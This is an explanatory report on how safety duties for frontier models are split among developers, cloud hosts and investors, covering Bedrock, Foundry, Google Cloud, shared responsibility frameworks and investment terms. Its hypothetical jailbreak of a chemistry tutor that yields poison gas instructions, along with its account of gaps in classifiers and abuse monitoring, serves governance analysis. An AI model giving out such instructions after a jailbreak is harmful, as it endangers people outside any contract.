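# Safety obligations of cloud hosts and strategic investors that serve frontier AI models

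## How a frontier model reaches users through another company's cloud

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. The companies that train these models sell access to them directly, but many businesses buy it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead, on the same bill as their storage and databases. At least two companies, the developer and the cloud provider, then stand between the model and its user. Both can do something to prevent harm, but it matters which of them has to, because if each leaves a safeguard to the other, neither will provide it.

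A *developer* is the company that trained a model. A *host* is a cloud company that runs another company's model and sells access to it. A *strategic investor* owns a stake in a developer and also does business with it. One company can play several of these roles. Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic worth about $74 billion on paper, as Fortune (2026) reported from an April filing. It also supplies Anthropic with chips and computing, sells Claude to its own cloud customers, and offers those customers its own competing models. Google trains the Gemini models, but in October 2026 it also began hosting models from its rival OpenAI. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) reports that Google also plans to put OpenAI's models into its own product Antigravity, which would make it a customer of its competitor. A host deciding whether a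 model is safe enough to sell may therefore be judging a competitor and its own investment at the same time.

### One request, from customer to answer

Suppose an insurer's claims software sends a question to Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, runs and sells models. The insurer can act first, by having its software record the question or refuse to send it. It can also switch on Guardrails, a set of filters for violence, hate speech, personal data and attempts to manipulate the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* explains that the customer sets the thresholds.

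AWS then checks the insurer's credentials. This check concerns the account more than the intended use of the model. By default, any account with the right permissions in AWS's online marketplace can use Bedrock's models. When an account first calls another developer's model, AWS starts the subscription in the background.

The question now reaches the model, which runs in an AWS account dedicated to Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot access that account, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The model may still decline to answer, because Anthropic trained it to decline certain requests.

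*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that, for Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps the question and the answer for up to 30 days, searches them for misuse, and does not share them with developers. The search uses classifiers, smaller automated systems that read requests or answers and flag dangerous ones, and an AWS employee may read what they flag. If AWS suspects a violation, it can write to the customer for an explanation. It may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or doesn't reply. Most of this happens after the insurer has its answer, but if images appear to show child sexual abuse, AWS may block the request immediately and report it to the authorities.

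The insurer and AWS could each have blocked, recorded or read this exchange. Anthropic could do none of these things during the exchange, although its usage rules also bind the insurer and it had influenced the exchange earlier by training the model.

If the insurer sends the same question through Claude Platform on AWS, it can use the same AWS credentials and pays through the same AWS account, but AWS only checks the caller and passes the request on. Anthropic runs the model and handles the text on infrastructure that it manages, which may be outside Amazon's cloud.

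### What there is to control

Some protection is built into the model itself, because developers train it to refuse certain requests. This learned behavior is stored in the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it remains when another company hosts the model. However, *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on new data, can change it.

Classifiers are separate from the weights, so someone has to run them alongside the model. A host that served the same weights without them would be selling a less guarded product under the same name. The same is true of customer checks, which determine who gets access, and of the *usage policy*, the rules on what customers may do with the model. Someone has to enforce that policy, which depends on *abuse monitoring*, or checking traffic, live or afterwards, for signs of misuse. Monitoring can catch misuse that a filter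 on single requests misses. Microsoft, for instance, built its system to look for recurring content and behaviour across a customer's requests.

Someone who stole the weights could bypass most of these safeguards by running the model without classifiers, customer checks or monitoring, so physical and digital protection of the weights counts as a safeguard too. The remaining two safeguards are the decisions whether to release a model at all and whether to withdraw it once something has gone wrong.

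### Four ways of serving a model

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the service itself. A customer's software sends requests to a model through Anthropic's API, the interface that programs use to reach it, and Anthropic can suspend customers who break its usage policy. Anthropic still depends on customers for some information. In *API Safeguards Tools*, it suggests, but does not require, that they attach a scrambled identifier for each end user so that it can trace a violation to one person.

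A developer can also run the service itself and sell it through a cloud account, as Anthropic does with Claude Platform on AWS. This service is easily confused with Claude on Bedrock. According to AWS (2026), Anthropic operates the serving system for Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS operates it for Bedrock, and most of the other differences follow from that. New Claude models and features reach Claude Platform on AWS on the day Anthropic launches them, whereas new features reach Bedrock only after AWS has integrated them. Each company sets the usage limits on the service it operates. A customer signing up for Claude Platform on AWS also submits a form to Anthropic stating the customer's country and intended use, and accepts Anthropic's usage policy in addition to AWS's service terms.

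AWS excludes Claude Platform on AWS from its standard security certifications and audit reports, and tells customers that they alone are responsible for checking whether the service meets their legal duties. It directs organisations that need those assurances to Bedrock. As a result, hospitals and government agencies, which have strong reasons to want a certified service, end up on the route where the developer sees least of what its model is doing.

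A cloud product's name doesn't reliably show which company operates the model. Microsoft sells both Claude and OpenAI's models through a service called Foundry, but it states that Anthropic operates Claude there. Customers can choose between Microsoft's infrastructure and Anthropic's for some models, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes an Anthropic-operated service in both cases. When Claude runs on Microsoft's machines, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays in storage there for Anthropic to review, while the classifier scores go to Anthropic's own systems. The strongest Claude models, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Google added a similar option in October 2026. *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) presented it as a companion to the Claude service that Google itself manages.

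OpenAI's models in Foundry are host-run, like those in Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude. Microsoft runs them in its own environment, isolated from any service OpenAI operates, and does not give OpenAI access to customers' prompts. Microsoft filters the traffic, and its employees review suspicious samples. According to Microsoft, customers must get approval through a registration form to change the filters or the monitoring.

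Google divides the work differently. Its rules for what it calls "Advanced AI" cover every version of Claude Fable and Mythos that it hosts, and several families of GPT models. According to Google Cloud, customers on its standard online terms must consent to a safety addendum, answer questions about their company and intended use, and accept Anthropic's terms before using Fable 5, which is a good deal more than Bedrock requires by default. Google then logs all prompts and answers for a limited time. Under Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, both Google and the developers run investigative tools on those logs. An earlier version of Google Cloud's rules named only Google.

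For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google also requires customers to share their data with Anthropic, at Anthropic's insistence. Anthropic can therefore look for misuse of Fable 5 on Google's cloud, but it receives none of the Fable 5 traffic that AWS stores on Bedrock. Google and AWS each run their own service, so who operates the service cannot explain the difference, which presumably comes from what Anthropic agreed with each host.

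When a developer releases a model's weights for download, anyone with enough computing power can host the model, including on their own premises. The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases models this way, and AWS customers can use them through Bedrock or load them into SageMaker, a more general AWS service for running models. In its guidance for organisations that want to restrict DeepSeek, AWS explains how administrators can search their own activity logs for newly created models with "deepseek" in the name. This leaves the customer to find the model without DeepSeek's involvement. OpenAI has also released downloadable models, called gpt-oss. AWS stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's other models on Bedrock but exempts gpt-oss. It gives no reason, though storing traffic would achieve less for a model that a misuser could run elsewhere.

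### Who holds which safeguard

The table compares the safeguards across the four routes. Claude in Foundry is in the second route column, and OpenAI's models in Foundry are in the third. "Not public" means that the companies' product documentation does not specify the point.

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Developer-run, bought through a cloud account | Host-run | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
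| Training in the model | Developer | Developer | Developer; a customer's fine-tuning can change a private copy | Developer at first, then anyone who retrains a copy |
| Classifiers | Developer | Developer | Host, sometimes with the developer; who built Bedrock's is not public | Whoever runs the copy |
| Customer checks and usage policy | Developer | Developer sets the policy; host checks the account | Host checks the customer; both companies' rules apply | Developer writes the licence; whoever runs the copy decides on checks |
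| Abuse monitoring | Developer | Developer | Host; on Google Cloud also the developer, for some models | Whoever runs the copy |
| Protection of the weights | Developer and its cloud suppliers; division not public | Developer and its cloud suppliers; division not public | Host, for the copy it runs; developer's say not public | Nobody |
| Release decision | Developer | Developer | Developer and host; terms not public | Developer, once |
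| Power to withdraw | Developer | Developer; host can cut off an account | Host; developer's right to demand it is not public | Nobody, beyond the copies they run |

The gap in the last row matters most in an emergency. For routine retirements, Google sets the dates for the Claude models it manages, and these can differ from Anthropic's own, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. In Foundry, Anthropic's schedule applies. But we can infer little from these schedules about what happens when a developer discovers a dangerous fault in a model that the host's paying customers are already using. In a recent case, OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra before its models arrived on Google Cloud, and Google's launch list included the older GPT-6 Astra instead, as Digital Matters noted. A developer can evidently keep a model off a host's list, but it is less clear whether it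 can force a host to take down a model already in service, because that depends on contracts that customers don't see.

OpenAI's arrangement with Google does not yet fit the table. Digital Matters found that Google described dedicated infrastructure in its own cloud, but that neither company disclosed who operates the serving system day to day.

### What each cloud now sells

Amazon and Microsoft both now offer Claude and GPT frontier models through their clouds. In November 2025 Microsoft could still call its cloud the only one to do so. Amazon offers both on Bedrock, including Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and sells Anthropic's full range through Claude Platform on AWS. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models and Claude up to Fable 5.2, with the restricted Mythos 5.2 available to selected customers.

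Google's cloud offers Google's own Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude, and on October 21, 2026, Google opened a private preview of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to selected businesses. Claude is available through two services, one managed by Google and one run by Anthropic, and they carry different models. Anthropic's list for the Google-managed service ends at Fable 5.1, while Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* promises every Claude model at launch on the Anthropic-run service. A Google customer who wants Fable 5.2 has to use the Anthropic-run service, which Anthropic monitors.

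## Shared responsibility models, from cloud security to AI

Cloud companies were dividing security duties with their customers long before they sold AI models. They call the written division a *shared responsibility model* ("model" here means a scheme, not an AI system). Several organisations have since adapted the scheme to AI, hoping to settle who must provide which safeguard.

### The original division

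When companies began moving their systems into rented data centres, many did not know whether they or the cloud provider would be liable for a breach. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) traces the shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between the two, to that confusion. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one physical machine into many virtual ones. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers whatever it puts there.

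The customer's share of the work depends on what it rents. If it rents a virtual machine, it must install the operating system's security updates and configure the firewall. If it only stores files in Amazon's S3 service, AWS looks after the operating system, and the customer decides how to encrypt the files and who may open them. Some duties fall to both AWS and the customer. For instance, AWS fixes flaws in its own infrastructure, while customers fix flaws in the systems they run on it.

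The industry divides cloud services into three types, which Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017) takes from the US standards agency NIST. *Infrastructure as a service* provides rented machines, *platform as a service* provides a managed platform on which customers build their own software, and *software as a service* provides finished software, such as web-based email. The provider's share of responsibility grows in that order, but Microsoft states that customers are always responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access rules.

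### Three versions for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published an early shared responsibility model for AI, *Generative AI* (Manral, 2023), on July 28, 2023. It divides the work between an "AI service provider" and an "AI service user", the business that builds an application. A business that trains and hosts a model on rented machines does all its own prompt filtering. On a managed platform, the provider hosts the model and is responsible for the security of the model and its training data. The provider "can" also supply some control over prompts, and the business handles the rest. Even when a business uses finished software, the paper leaves much of the prompt filtering to that business, which is odd because it has the least access to the model. The Cloud Security Alliance has since replaced the two parties with a chain of five roles and is now extending that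 chain to AI agents.

Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers and expects different protections at each. The platform layer contains the AI model and the infrastructure that runs it, and it needs filters on requests and answers. The application layer is the software that sends requests to the model, often with documents or instructions added. It needs a safety system that inspects the added material and any connections to other software. The usage layer is what people do with the result. Protection here depends on access controls, staff training and rules on acceptable use.

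Microsoft handles most of the platform and application layers in its own finished products, such as Copilot. On a managed platform, according to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, customers choose the model and are accountable for the application's safety systems. This scheme dates from 2024 or earlier and was still in use in June 2026, when Ke and Jahnke (2026) presented the same three-layer table for Microsoft in *Secure and Govern AI and Agents with Microsoft Agent 365*. Microsoft now also has a separate scheme for AI agents.

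The newest version is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Anthropic, Meta and Cisco. Employees of Google and Amazon, among others, reviewed it before CoSAI's board approved it on May 26, 2026. The framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. The information layer covers data and who may use it. The model provider is the developer, which now has its own layer.

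CoSAI's main rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, though several companies may work on a safeguard. Its tables distinguish the "accountable" party, who answers for the result, from the "responsible" party, who does the work, and from others who give support. CoSAI departs from the single-party rule for the most autonomous AI agents, giving the agent platform and the application's builder "shared accountability" for what the agent does.

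AWS had not published an AI version of its shared responsibility model when CoSAI finished its framework. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* repeats the cloud model's division of responsibility between AWS and the customer. It gives no role to the companies that trained most of the models sold on Bedrock.

### One dangerous answer under three schemes

Suppose a company sells the public a chemistry tutor built on a model that one firm trained and another hosts. A user writes a *jailbreak*, a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, and the tutor returns working instructions for making a poisonous gas. The tutoring company is the host's customer, and it built and runs the application. All three schemes would class the host's service as a managed platform. The table shows who would be responsible for each safeguard that failed.

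| Safeguard that failed | Manral | Microsoft | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training to refuse | Provider, if "security of the model" includes refusals | Microsoft and the customer share model design and tuning | Developer |
| Filters around the model | Provider may supply some; customer handles the rest | Microsoft, through built-in filters | Developer is accountable; customer does the work; host supports |
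| Checks inside the tutor | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Rules for the tutor's users | Not addressed | Customer | Customer |

The schemes all make the tutoring company responsible for its own software. They differ most on who is responsible for the filters around the model, the safeguard most likely to stop a jailbreak once the model's training has failed. Manral leaves most of the filtering to the customer, Microsoft takes it on as host, and CoSAI holds the developer accountable.

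CoSAI's division of responsibility is hard to apply to Bedrock, where Anthropic has no access to Claude's traffic and so would answer for filtering that it can neither monitor nor adjust. CoSAI's table also gives the host only a supporting role in content filtering. That is hard to reconcile with its description of the company that serves a model, which includes a duty to "monitor and validate outputs" for safety. After an incident, the host and the developer could each cite a different part of CoSAI's framework to argue that the other was responsible.

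*An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, by the security consultant Chuvala, applies CoSAI's layers to Claude without the endorsement of CoSAI or Anthropic. It assigns the platform layer on Bedrock to AWS. It assigns the model layer to Anthropic everywhere, along with abuse monitoring of the model's output, but on Bedrock AWS does that monitoring. The mapping also classifies Bedrock as rented infrastructure, while CoSAI lists it as a managed platform. The difference matters because CoSAI expects customers on rented infrastructure to supply all the guardrails themselves.

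Chuvala suggests splitting an activity into smaller ones when two companies seem to own it. For example, an application's uptime and the availability of the model behind it are separate activities with separate owners. In the tutor's case, "content filtering" could become two duties, one for the host's filter and one for the filter the tutoring company adds. This would probably work, but the companies would have to agree on the division before an incident, and any duty they forgot to list would have no owner.

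Microsoft's version assigns the design and tuning of the model to Microsoft and the customer, although neither of them trained a third-party model. Microsoft does write that security duties generally fall to whoever performs the task, which would include the developer, but its table has no column for developers. Microsoft also applies filters by default to nearly all models in Foundry, against risks such as hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and attempts to manipulate the model. Dangerous chemistry isn't on that list, though the violence filter might catch some of it. For models on some pay-per-use connections, Microsoft lets the customer turn the filter off. If the tutoring company had done so, Microsoft could reasonably blame it for the answer, but the scheme leaves unclear whether giving customers that option also transfers the duty to them.

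The schemes offer less help with warning the developer afterwards. The same jailbreak may work on every cloud that sells the model, so the developer needs to hear about it quickly. CoSAI makes the organisation using the AI responsible for incident plans and post-incident reviews. It also asks users to report problems and hosts to give notice of platform incidents, but its list of the host's duties does not include telling the developer that a jailbreak has succeeded. None of the schemes provides for anyone injured by the gas, and CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to contracts and the law.

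It is unclear whether CoSAI meant its framework to cover this case. A notice at the end puts "safety" and harmful content outside the project's scope, although the framework has a table row for content filtering. Its worked example is a security failure, in which an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data from a connected database. The duties in that example are easy to separate. The developer is responsible for the model's weakness to such tricks, the host for keeping customers' systems apart, the application's builder for the chatbot's access to the database, and the organisation using the application for classifying the data. In the tutor's case, the harm is in the answer itself, with no leaked data or database to secure, and at least three companies had a chance to stop it.

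### Where the analogy fails

The cloud scheme has two parties because a cloud company normally controls everything it is responsible for. A host that runs another company's model does not, and Microsoft's arrangements for Claude depart from its own table. Microsoft manages the connection, but Anthropic processes the prompts and answers under its own terms and may review flagged content, even when Claude runs on Microsoft's machines. InfoQ (2026) found that Microsoft offered no European data zone for Claude, and quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids the use of Claude through Foundry on these grounds. The bank had presumably already accepted Microsoft, but it would have had to assess Anthropic separately.

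Adding a column for the developer, as CoSAI did, deals with much of this. The assumption about whom the safeguards protect is harder to fix. A business that leaves its cloud storage open usually suffers along with the people whose data it holds, so it has a strong reason to be careful. AI safeguards also protect people who have no dealings with the developer, the host or the customer, such as the victim of the poisonous gas, who never agreed to any division of duties and could not have read the settings.

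In the cloud scheme, the customer is also the party under attack, whereas with AI the customer or one of its users may be the attacker. Leaving a filter to the customer's discretion makes sense if its purpose is to keep the customer's own product presentable, since a crime novelist's writing tool, for example, may well need a looser one. It makes much less sense if the purpose is to stop the customer from obtaining something dangerous. Hosts' service terms also pass duties to customers, but signing them will do little to deter someone who intends to misuse a model.

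Customers also know much less about a model than about their own security settings. A firewall's owner can read its rules and work out which traffic they let through, whereas the owner of the chemistry tutor can test how often the model refuses dangerous requests but cannot examine the training that produced those refusals. CoSAI acknowledges "limited visibility" into training data and model behaviour as a risk of finished AI software, yet on managed platforms it still makes the customer responsible for evaluating the model. Evaluations can also go out of date. Chuvala warns that behaviour may change between minor versions, and advises customers to demand notice of such changes in their contracts.

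Cloud customers cannot inspect AWS's buildings, so they rely on independent auditors, whose findings appear in standard documents called SOC reports. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues that AI needs an equivalent, because naming the responsible party does not prove that it did the work. CoSAI's examples of minimum evidence include a SOC 2 report from a cloud provider, but its examples for a developer are all documents the developer could write itself: documentation of the model and its training data, a list of software components, and the results of bias tests and *red-teaming* (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave).

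### The case for dividing duties anyway

Defenders of the approach can accept most of these criticisms. *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls the cloud scheme a "highly relevant blueprint" for AI. Security Boulevard points out that the cloud version has grey zones too, and credits its success to making expectations clear. Customers can get this benefit without seeing a model's training data. For example, if two companies each assume the other is running a classifier, they will discover the mistake as soon as they have to write down which of them runs it.

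CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* describes what happens when nobody has clear responsibility. The developer blames the customer's configuration, the host blames the customer, the application team blames the model, and the repair is delayed. Its main real example is Air Canada, which had to honour a discount in 2024 after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. CoSAI attributes the failure to nobody at the airline being clearly responsible for what the chatbot could promise. That is a fair argument for naming owners, but the case concerns one company's control of its own product, and the ruling didn't have to divide blame between a developer and a host.

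The defenders are right about safeguards that are missing because someone overlooked them. Their reply is weaker when the scheme assigns responsibility to a company that lacks the means to act, as CoSAI's does when it makes the developer accountable for filters on a service the host runs. It would be more sensible to hold whoever runs a filter accountable for it and for telling the developer what got through. Hosts seem to recognise that their duties change with their role. *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Microsoft has revised its internal AI standard to reflect its different roles in developing and deploying models.

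None of these schemes is binding by itself. CoSAI advises organisations to write consequences and remedies into their contracts with suppliers. The tutoring company can do that with its host, if it is large enough to negotiate. But the developer's own access and powers depend on its contract with the host, to which the tutoring company is not a party.

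## What strategic investors' agreements say about safety and control

A developer's contract with its host is usually secret. More of it becomes public when the host also owns part of the developer, because companies announce large investments, competition authorities ask about them, and a company selling shares to the public must disclose what it owes. The best documented agreements are Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The published terms are exact about money and fairly specific about who may use the models, but almost none of them require an investor to do anything about safety.

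### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. By late 2024 it had invested about $13.75 billion, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission. The two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, when Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's commercial company, a stake worth about $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. The companies amended the agreement in 2026 without announcing a new percentage, and later investors may have diluted Microsoft's share.

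The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, end by 2030. OpenAI's definition of research excludes the model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those for longer. A company with the weights and this code could technically run a model without OpenAI's classifiers, or retrain it to refuse less. The announcement doesn't specify whether the contract allows either. In 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a broad view of an earlier version of the licence. In a remark that FTC staff quote, he said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

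Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's licence was exclusive, and Azure was the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's API, except to US national security customers. Both arrangements were to last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI matches people at most intellectual work. An independent panel of experts would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In a later joint statement with OpenAI, Microsoft described its exclusive licence as unchanged.

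The 2026 amendment ended Microsoft's exclusivity, which had been due to last until AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but OpenAI can now license its technology to others and sell all its products through any cloud. New OpenAI products must still launch on Azure first, with one exception. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technical progress.

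Microsoft briefly held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership. A company spokesperson said at the time that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI and that there would be regular stakeholder meetings, partly to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". This statement of intent leaves open whether Microsoft could act if a model worried it. The companies also had a joint safety board to review releases.

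### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic's investors have less formal power than one might expect from the size of their investments. The company listed its shares in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing required it to publish its ownership, its debts and many of its contracts. The table gives the main figures for its three cloud hosts, taken from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) and Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Anthropic projected the ownership figures shortly before the listing.

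| Host | Share of Anthropic | Minimum cloud spending | Period | When Anthropic can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't remedy it |
| Google | 13.7% | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Not reported |
| Microsoft | Not reported; joined a $26 billion private share sale | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |

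According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon's stake in Anthropic could rise to 23.8% because it still holds notes (loans that it can convert into shares) from its early investments. But Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which generally carries no votes, so neither can outvote anyone on whether to release a model. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally gain a vote only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A company belonging to Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally chooses a majority of the directors.

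The investors have other ways to apply pressure, most directly through money that Anthropic has yet to receive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, and that Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity. Anthropic redacted both the targets and the units. Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 30, 2026, and had $15 billion left to provide under its financing agreement, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). If Anthropic delayed a model because of poor test results, it could therefore miss a revenue target and lose funding as well as sales, even if nobody at Google had asked for an earlier release.

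If Anthropic spends less than the minimum it has committed to spend with Amazon or Google, it must pay the difference, so withdrawing a popular model would cut its income but not these bills. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. Still, Anthropic could afford to pause for some time. Sean calculated that before the listing it had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, against $69.8 billion due over the following year on all its computing and infrastructure contracts.

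If Amazon allowed someone to steal Claude's weights, or stopped running the classifiers on Bedrock, Anthropic could end its $110 billion commitment only if this counted as a material breach of that contract. It is unclear from the reported cancellation terms whether it would.

Anthropic also depends on its hosts to reach customers. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The marketplaces bill the customers, take a fee and pass on the rest. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon also depends on Anthropic, whose commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the business AWS has under contract but has not yet delivered. Amazon would therefore lose heavily if it damaged Anthropic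 or discovered that Anthropic's models were unsafe to sell.

### What the competition authorities found

The public knows less about Amazon's and Google's rights to Claude than about Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models. The FTC's report fills some of the gap. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information on their partnerships. It then published the findings with names and many details removed, so readers often can't tell which partnership a finding concerns.

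The FTC staff wrote that "multiple" partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods and source code, in certain cases with rights to test or sell it. The staff studied only three partnerships, and two of those were Anthropic's, so Amazon or Google (or both) must have had some access of this kind. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. The staff added that the companies had used these rights to varying degrees.

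A parity clause effectively required at least one developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as current as those on its own API, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. The FTC's concern was competition, but the clause also rules out a sensible safety precaution. A developer might otherwise offer a new model only on its own service for a few weeks, monitor the traffic, and fix the problems it finds before giving the model to a host. Under a parity clause, it must launch in both places at once or wait until the host is ready. Developer-run services such as Claude Platform on AWS offer a way around this, because the developer can monitor the traffic from launch day.

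The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the information from the companies ended in September 2024, before the current agreements. Commissioners Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships to decide whether it could investigate them as mergers. In 2024 it decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's partnership with Anthropic qualified. In March 2025 it reached the same result for Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had not moved from "material influence" over OpenAI to actual control. Merger law concerns who can steer a company's commercial policy, not who is responsible for its models, so a regulator can accept that an investor has influence over a developer without giving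 the investor any such responsibility.

### The few words on safety

The clearest mention of safety in the published terms dates from October 2025, when OpenAI wrote that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

The wording could apply to every model under the licence or, on the more natural reading, only to those that come after AGI. It doesn't specify which company must build the guardrails, which company decides whether they are appropriate, or what happens if they are missing. The full contract may answer these questions. Under the published wording, though, it would be hard to show that Microsoft had broken a promise unless it used a covered model with no guardrails at all.

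Microsoft left the phrase out of its summary of the 2026 amendment. The condition may still apply, because an amendment normally leaves in force whatever it doesn't change, and the summary covers only a few points. But neither company has publicly confirmed that the condition survives, and the licence it qualifies has about six years left.

Other terms from 2025 sound like safety measures but may have had a different purpose. The expert panel would have checked whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which determined when exclusivity and certain payments ended. The announcement gave the panel no role in judging whether the resulting model was safe. The 2026 amendment ended exclusivity and stopped tying the payments to technical progress, so the panel, if it still exists, has much less to decide. The 2025 agreement also applied "compute thresholds", or limits based on the amount of computing, to any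 AGI that Microsoft developed with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI had declared AGI itself. These limits could slow a dangerous project, but they could equally protect OpenAI from a rival using OpenAI's inventions. OpenAI put the thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they would not have affected Microsoft's ordinary work at the time.

The same agreement allowed OpenAI to release downloadable models that met "requisite capability criteria". OpenAI did not publish the criteria. If they set an upper limit on capability, this is probably the term with the most effect on safety, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. But the criteria might have protected Microsoft's sales instead.

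Anthropic's safety commitments are part of its own corporate structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty falls on Anthropic and its directors, and Amazon and Google do not take on any of it by buying shares. It is also uncertain how firmly the duty would hold in a conflict over releasing a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and sees the trust as serving good governance more than AI safety.

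The redacted parts of the financing agreements could contain a safety clause. Rijo's examples of redacted terms are all commercial, such as chip prices and revenue targets. US securities rules let a company withhold a term only if it treats the term as both immaterial and private or confidential. If the redacted passages give Amazon or Google a safety duty, Anthropic must have judged that duty immaterial to investors.

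### Leverage without a duty

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when its staff finished their report, warned in the FTC's press release that partnerships of this kind "can create lock-in" and reveal sensitive information. Khan was defending competition, but critics can extend the argument to safety. A developer that relies on one company for computing, funding and customers will find it hard to refuse when that company wants a model sooner or with fewer restrictions. If the model then causes harm, the investor can avoid accountability for a release it influenced by saying that the developer made the decision.

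The terms support part of this. Revenue targets and minimum spending both reward early and wide release, and no published clause rewards a delay. However, these documents contain little evidence of an investor forcing a release. The FTC staff described consultation rights as a "potential" route to influence, and three large hosts now compete for Anthropic's business. The pressure probably comes more from Anthropic's own spending commitments than from any host's demands.

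Microsoft and OpenAI present their relationship as a benefit to safety. OpenAI described it in 2025 as a shared effort to advance AI responsibly, and the promised meetings on safety and security are consistent with that description. The argument is that Microsoft would lose customers after a serious failure, because it puts OpenAI's models into Copilot and sells them to businesses under its own name. Microsoft also has engineers who can test a model properly, and more access to the technology than an outside auditor is likely to get. The exchange of employees and technical information that worries a competition authority is also useful for finding faults.

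A large investor can act as a check in practice. Amazon warned US officials about Claude Fable 5 in 2026 despite owning a large part of Anthropic. But no published term required Amazon to test the model or report its findings. Amazon also sells competing models, so its motives are open to question in a way that an independent tester's would not be.

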